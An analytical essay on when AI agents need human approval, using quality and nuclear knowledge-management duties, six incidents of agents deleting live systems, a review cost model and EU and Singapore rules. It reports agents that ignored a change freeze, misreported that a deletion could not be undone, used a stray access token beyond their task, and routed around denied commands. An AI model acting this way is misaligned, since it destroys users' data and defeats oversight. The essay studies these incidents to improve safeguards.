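An agent that completes a short test of 20 such tasks without a mistake could still have a true error rate of nearly 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That rate may be fine for drafting a report, but it is much too high for deleting jobs without approval.

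### Duties that companies already have

Companies certified to ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, already have to manage what their staff know. Clause 7.1.6, added in the 2015 edition, requires them to work out what knowledge they need to run their processes and deliver what they promise, maintain that knowledge, and make it available as far as necessary. When their needs change, they must consider what they already know and how to get any further knowledge they need.

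The clause doesn't require the company to write this knowledge down. Its notes mention capturing undocumented knowledge and experience only as an example of a source of knowledge. A company could reasonably satisfy an auditor with a mentoring program, which would leave nothing for an agent to read. So ISO 9001 certification is not evidence that a company's documents are ready for agents, although the list of necessary knowledge would be a good place to start writing.

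Nuclear operators face stricter expectations, because their plants often outlast the careers of the people who built them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards require organizations to manage knowledge and information as a resource. Its 2006 guide *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* describes a method from the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American power company. Managers give each employee two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how soon the employee is likely to leave and one for how critical and hard to replace the employee's knowledge is. They multiply the two, and a result of 20 or more requires immediate action.

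An accountant who will retire within a year (5) and is almost the only person who understands the year-end close (4) would score 20. This method starts with people, whereas writing an entry after each mistake or repeated question starts with problems that have already appeared. A company with many employees close to retirement should probably do both, because questions nobody has asked yet will be hardest to answer once those employees leave.

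Nuclear guidance also has a stricter rule for documents that don't match reality. Under configuration management, a plant's design requirements, documents and physical equipment must all match. When two of them differ, staff have to find out which is wrong and correct it, rather than always trusting the same one. That takes far more work than adding a sentence to an agent's instructions. Few billing departments could do it for every entry, but they could do it for the handful of jobs that the year-end close depends on.

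## Deciding what an agent may do alone

Even careful documentation will miss some constraints, so a company still has to decide which actions an agent may take without a person's approval. That decision depends on the argument's fourth premise, that the errors an uninformed agent fails to notice outweigh what its autonomy saves. Since mid-2025, several companies and their customers have described how AI tools damaged live systems, and their accounts provide a rough test of this premise.

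### Six incidents

| Incident | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | An agent deleted a customer's live database | Poor judgment |
| Amazon's cloud, December 2025 | A cost-tracking service went down in one region | Excessive permissions |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | An agent deleted a teaching platform and its database | Poor judgment |
| Amazon's online shop, March 2026 | An engineer followed an AI tool's bad advice | Missing local knowledge |
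| PocketOS, April 2026 | An agent deleted a live database and its backups | Excessive permissions |
| Swedish television, October 2026 | The finished edit of a season disappeared | Disputed |

The last column is a matter of judgment, because most of these incidents had several causes. Permissions played some part in nearly all of them, since an agent can delete only what it has access to. The table lists permissions as the main cause only where someone had granted far more access than the work needed. It lists poor judgment as the main cause where the agent already had the instruction or fact that should have stopped it.

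Replit's coding agent had the right instruction but didn't follow it. According to Fortune (2025), the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent during a freeze on all changes and had told it not to proceed without approval. It deleted a database covering more than 1,200 executives anyway. It then reported that the deletion couldn't be rolled back, but The Stack found a rollback feature in Replit's quick-start guide, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. Both the prohibition and the remedy were therefore in writing. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which would have protected the data whatever the agent did.

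The DataTalks.Club case seems at first to be one of missing knowledge. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the platform and blogs as alexeyondata, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records what it has built in a "state file", which was on his old laptop. Without that file, Terraform behaved as though nothing existed, and the agent, Claude Code, began building duplicates of everything. The agent could not have learned where the file was by searching the new laptop.

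But the duplicates did little harm. Grigorev stopped the agent, asked it to delete only the new copies, and gave it the old state file to compare against. The old file listed the live platform, but the agent didn't check it. It replaced the current file with the old one and told Terraform to destroy everything listed. The command deleted two and a half years of students' work along with the automatic backups, and Amazon took a day to restore the database from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see. The agent had earlier advised him to keep his two projects separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

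PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent was working on a test system when it ran into a problem with a login credential. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that the token could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds, and on Saturday morning rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

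The agent also showed poor judgment. It guessed that the volume belonged only to the test system, and it broke a written rule against destructive commands. But a token restricted to web addresses would have made the guess harmless. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the hosting company, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data.

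Crane's title refers to the explanation the agent wrote afterward, and Replit's agent wrote a similar one. Neither is good evidence of a cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake will write something plausible, whether or not it describes what happened.

According to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes before the December outage, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment," which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed access controls that had been set wrongly and said any tool could have caused the same problem. Amazon has an interest in defending its product, but the two accounts are compatible. Neither account shows whether Kiro lacked some fact that the engineers knew.

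The shop incident fits the argument best. Amazon says that an engineer followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool and the engineer both needed some indication that the page was wrong. This was also the only case in which a person acted on the AI's advice instead of the AI acting itself, and the mistake still got through. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document had first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools.

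Nobody outside the production can classify the television case. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites a newspaper's sources who blamed the deletion on an agent with access to the production server, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed "the human factor."

These incidents support only part of the premise. They leave little doubt that one mistake can do far more damage than an agent's work is worth, as in Grigorev's case, where the saving was a few dollars a month. They are much weaker evidence that missing local knowledge is the usual cause. They are also a skewed sample, because people write about sudden, dramatic losses. A quiet failure, such as a billing file that stops updating in November and isn't noticed until January, is unlikely to be reported publicly.

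Larger collections have the same bias. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorted 199 incidents by root cause. The largest group, with 82 incidents, involved untrusted instructions, such as commands that an attacker hides in a web page. Mistakes from missing local knowledge would probably fall mostly under "wrong target," which had 25 incidents, or about 13 percent. But a security catalog tends to over-represent attacks, and 30 of these incidents happened in vendors' evaluation environments. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates real harm from demonstrations in its 487 records, which makes it more useful for learning what has gone wrong in practice.

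### When review pays

The earlier arithmetic for the billing cleanup assumed that a check always finds the hidden user. Amazon's engineer shows why that is too generous. A better rule needs four quantities:

- *q* is the chance that an action breaks an unwritten constraint.
- *L* is the loss if it does.
- *d* is the share of such errors that the reviewer catches.
- *r* is the cost of the review.

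Review pays when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *r*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 percent of an agent's actions break an unwritten constraint and that reviewing an action costs $100 of somebody's time. Whether the review is worth the cost depends heavily on the reviewer and on whether anyone can undo the action.

| | *d* | *L* | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer knows the local system | 80% | $50,000 | $800 | $100 |
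| The reviewer doesn't know it | 10% | $50,000 | $100 | $100 |
| The reviewer knows it, and the action can be undone | 80% | $500 | $8 | $100 |

In the first row, the review is worth eight times what it costs. In the second, the company only breaks even, although its records will show that a person approved every action. In the third, the review loses money even if the reviewer is excellent.

With a good reviewer and a $50,000 loss, review costs more than it saves when *q* is below 0.25 percent, or one action in 400. With the same reviewer and *q* at 2 percent, review costs more than it saves when the loss is below $6,250.

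Reviewers sometimes block actions that were fine, and the rule leaves out the cost of those delays, which belongs in *r*. The rule also treats a 2 percent chance of losing $50,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $1,000, which is reasonable for a large company that takes thousands of such risks. A small firm that couldn't survive the loss should pay for review even when it costs much more than the average loss it prevents.

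### Who should review

Companies usually send an agent's work to a senior technical employee for review, but this can be the wrong choice when a constraint is unwritten. A senior engineer could read every line of a billing job and approve its deletion, while a junior accountant would object on seeing the file's name. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. A request to delete the billing job looks the same whether or not the accounts team uses its output.

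Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help much. If two engineers each catch 10 percent of such errors independently, together they catch 19 percent. On the figures above, their reviews cost $200 and provide $190 of benefit. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because people with the same job tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge.

Technical review still matters for catching technical mistakes, and catching some errors takes both technical and organizational knowledge. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code review, describes AI-written code that looked valid but rested on wrong assumptions about the company's system. The code might have passed a quick review, and would have taken down the live database.

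Often the company won't know who has the relevant knowledge, but it can still ask cheaply by grouping requests. Suppose the billing agent proposes deleting 40 jobs, and one person in each of 12 departments spends five minutes reviewing the list. The review takes an hour in total. At $100 an hour, it costs $2.50 per job, so it is worth doing even when few jobs have hidden users. The question has to be in the readers' terms, though. With accountants, "does anyone open these files?" will work better than "does anyone depend on these jobs?"

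A reviewer's knowledge helps only if the reviewer can see what the agent is about to do. Grigorev knew his own platform thoroughly and teaches Terraform, as he told Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. When the agent began building duplicates, he saw a long list of new resources, knew that they already existed, and stopped it. About an hour later, the agent said it would use Terraform's destroy command. This time Grigorev had no list to compare with what he knew, only the agent's statement, which sounded logical to him, and he let it run.

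A company can measure *d* by slipping a few requests that break a known constraint into the reviewer's queue, after making sure that they can't run if she approves them. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 has an estimated *d* of 80 percent, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. This is precise enough to distinguish her from someone who catches 10 percent.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw permission requests from an agent, some of which went beyond its task. People who approved actions one at a time let through 40 percent of the overreaching requests. People in an automatic mode let through 46 percent of those they saw, and people who had written their own policies beforehand let through 67 percent. The policies also determined which requests people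 saw, so the last figure doesn't prove that writing a policy makes people careless. Participants in all three groups would presumably have caught less overreach if recognizing it had required a fact about a company they had never worked for.

### Making mistakes cheap to undo

On the same invented figures, an unreviewed action has an expected cost of $1,000. A good reviewer reduces this to $300, including $100 for her time. If the company instead makes the action reversible, so that a mistake costs $500, the expected cost falls to $10. Reversibility is therefore cheaper than review if it costs less than $290 per action, and it usually costs far less. It also works when nobody at the company knows about the constraint. For these reasons, a company should deal with irreversible actions before it hires or trains reviewers.

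The companies in these incidents mostly responded by making deletions harder to carry out or easier to undo. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion, including those requested directly by a program. Grigorev moved his state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection, and set up backups outside Terraform's control. His system also restores a copy of the database every night and checks that the copy is readable. That step is easy to skip, but both he and Crane had counted on backups that disappeared along with the data.

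Being able to undo an action for a limited time helps only if someone notices the mistake within that time. Forty-eight hours is long enough to notice that a website is down, but it would not have helped the accounts team, which opens its file once a year. Restoring the program is not always enough either, because the weeks of figures it failed to produce may be gone.

For the billing cleanup, a trial change would work better than a recycle bin. The agent could leave the job running and move its output to a holding folder for 13 months. At year-end, the accountants would notice that their file was gone and ask about it, and somebody would move it back with no figures missing. The company would pay for a little storage, and someone would have to handle an awkward phone call.

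Staged changes help with mistakes that someone can recognize in advance. The agent lists its proposed changes, and none take effect until a person has reviewed the list, removed any unwanted items, and approved the rest. Railway already offered this on its website, but the agent bypassed it by sending a command directly to an older part of the system. A safeguard that covers only the route people normally use won't restrain an agent that tries other routes.

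*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives when someone denies a request. If a reviewer refuses one command, the agent may therefore achieve the same result with another. Grigorev came to think that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command, and the PocketOS case supports his view.

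### Approval fatigue

People who approve requests all day often stop reading them. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The study warns against treating a long run of approvals as a sign of trust, since the person may only have been tired or in a hurry. This matters because some tools use past approvals to decide what to allow in future.

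*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of reports of agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files, concludes that users can't reliably prevent such damage or recover from it. It traces the causes to the model, the harness that runs the model's commands, and the user who reviews approval requests. In 42 percent of the reports, the harm reached files outside the project, which a tired reviewer thinking only about the project could easily overlook.

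Because reviewers tire, *d* depends on how much they have to read. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, four of which break a constraint. If a reviewer reads all 200 and catches only 20 percent of the errors, she stops fewer than one a day. Suppose the company instead sends her only the 40 requests that would be hardest to undo, including three that break a constraint. If she catches 80 percent of those errors, she stops more than two a day while reading a fifth as many requests.

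*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether the user can undo the action, so that she can approve a change to a draft quickly and take more time over a deletion. To help her spot local constraints, a prompt might also show who last used the file and which departments have seen the request.

People can supervise an agent without approving each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it looks wrong. This probably suits people with enough local knowledge to recognize a mistake, but someone new to the company has little basis for recognizing one.

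### Estimating the chance of a mistake

Of the four quantities, *q* is the hardest to estimate, because it is the rate at which an agent breaks constraints that nobody has listed. A company can work out *r* from salaries, test its reviewers for *d*, and get a fair idea of *L* by asking what a lost file would cost.

The company's incident log will usually give too low an estimate of *q*. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off approvals for their agents. Two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. The developers had just made both tables as temporary ones and meant to rebuild them, so the deletions did no harm and the company didn't count them as security incidents. The same setup could have destroyed something important the next day, but anyone estimating *q* from the log would have found no incidents.

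Published collections of failures are no substitute, because they don't record how many actions went well and so can't show how often agents fail. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rated 326 of 547 coding-agent failures as high or critical in severity, and 31 percent involved data loss. These figures indicate how bad reported failures are, but they probably overstate the typical loss, since few people report trivial ones.

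A better method is to draw a random sample of the agent's past actions and have people with local knowledge examine each one closely. If they find four broken constraints in 200 actions, the estimate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 5 percent. That range is wide, but it is often precise enough for a company to decide whether to require review. With a good reviewer and a $50,000 loss, the benefit of review is between about $220 and $2,000, which is more than it costs even at the low end. A more exact estimate would be worth having only if the benefit were close to the cost.

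A clean record can be weak evidence that an agent is safe. A company needs about 1,200 fairly independent actions without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that *q* is below one in 400. If an agent deletes 1,200 files because of one assumption about what "unused" means, the company has tested only one decision. Mistakes also take time to appear, so the company can't count a deletion from March as safe until the next year-end has passed.

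### Widening autonomy by area

The rule gives different answers for different actions, so it makes little sense to call an agent trusted or untrusted as a whole. For the billing system, a company might start like this:

| Action | If it goes wrong | Starting arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| List jobs that look unused | Someone wastes an hour | The agent works alone |
| Change when a report runs | Staff complain the next morning | The agent works alone, and someone checks a weekly sample |
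| Move a job's output to a holding folder | Someone asks where the file went | The agent tells every department first |
| Delete a job and its past output | The figures may be gone for good | Accounts and the system's owner both approve |
| Send a payment | The money may not come back | The agent prepares it and a person sends it |

As the agent builds up a record in one row, the company can loosen the limits in that row. Good work on report times is poor evidence about deletions, because the two depend on different unwritten facts. The company should also review the limits when it changes the model, reorganizes a department or connects the agent to a new system, because the agent's record comes from the old arrangement.

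Marx and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which an agent's authority depends on how routine the task is, how serious its consequences are, how clear the goal is and how much relevant knowledge is available. In one of their examples, a system inspects painted car parts by itself, but when an unfamiliar part arrives, a person starts checking the system's decisions. Marx and colleagues also want agents to detect when they lack the knowledge for a task, and then to give up some authority and ask.

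A company can't depend on that last idea yet, though it is attractive. In the experiments on incomplete tasks, agents rarely asked about a restriction that nobody had mentioned, and usually broke it. A fixed rule that refers every permanent deletion to the accounts department works even when the agent sees no reason to ask.

For questions that the agent does recognize, it needs the name of someone who can answer. Each row of the table should list a contact and a deputy, both with time set aside to reply. The company also has to decide what happens when neither responds. The agent should not take any irreversible action in that case, because otherwise it would be treating a week's vacation in the accounts department as permission.

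### What the rules require of overseers

The best-known legal requirements for human oversight, those in the European Union's AI Act, cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that cleans up billing jobs would normally not be covered, however much damage it could do to its owner.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support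 they need.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

Neither article expressly requires an overseer to know the organization that uses the system. Article 14 is about understanding the AI system. A deployer could argue that a week's training on the software satisfies Article 26, and a regulator could reply that nobody is competent to oversee hiring at a hospital without knowing how its wards run. The regulator's reading seems better, and the word "necessary" allows it, but the text doesn't settle the question.

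Article 26 also requires deployers to keep, for at least six months, any of the system's automatic logs that they control. A company that deletes the logs after six months could find a mistake at year-end and have no record of what the agent did in the spring.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organizations to limit what agents can reach, require human approval at important points such as before irreversible actions, introduce agents gradually, and check that oversight is working. The framework addresses the problem in the six incidents much more directly than the EU's articles do, and it applies to an ordinary billing agent as well as to a hiring system. But it is voluntary, so it doesn't require overseers to know the local system either. A company that wants reviewers with that knowledge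 will have to require it in its own rules, for example by letting people approve deletions in the billing system only after they have worked through a year-end close.
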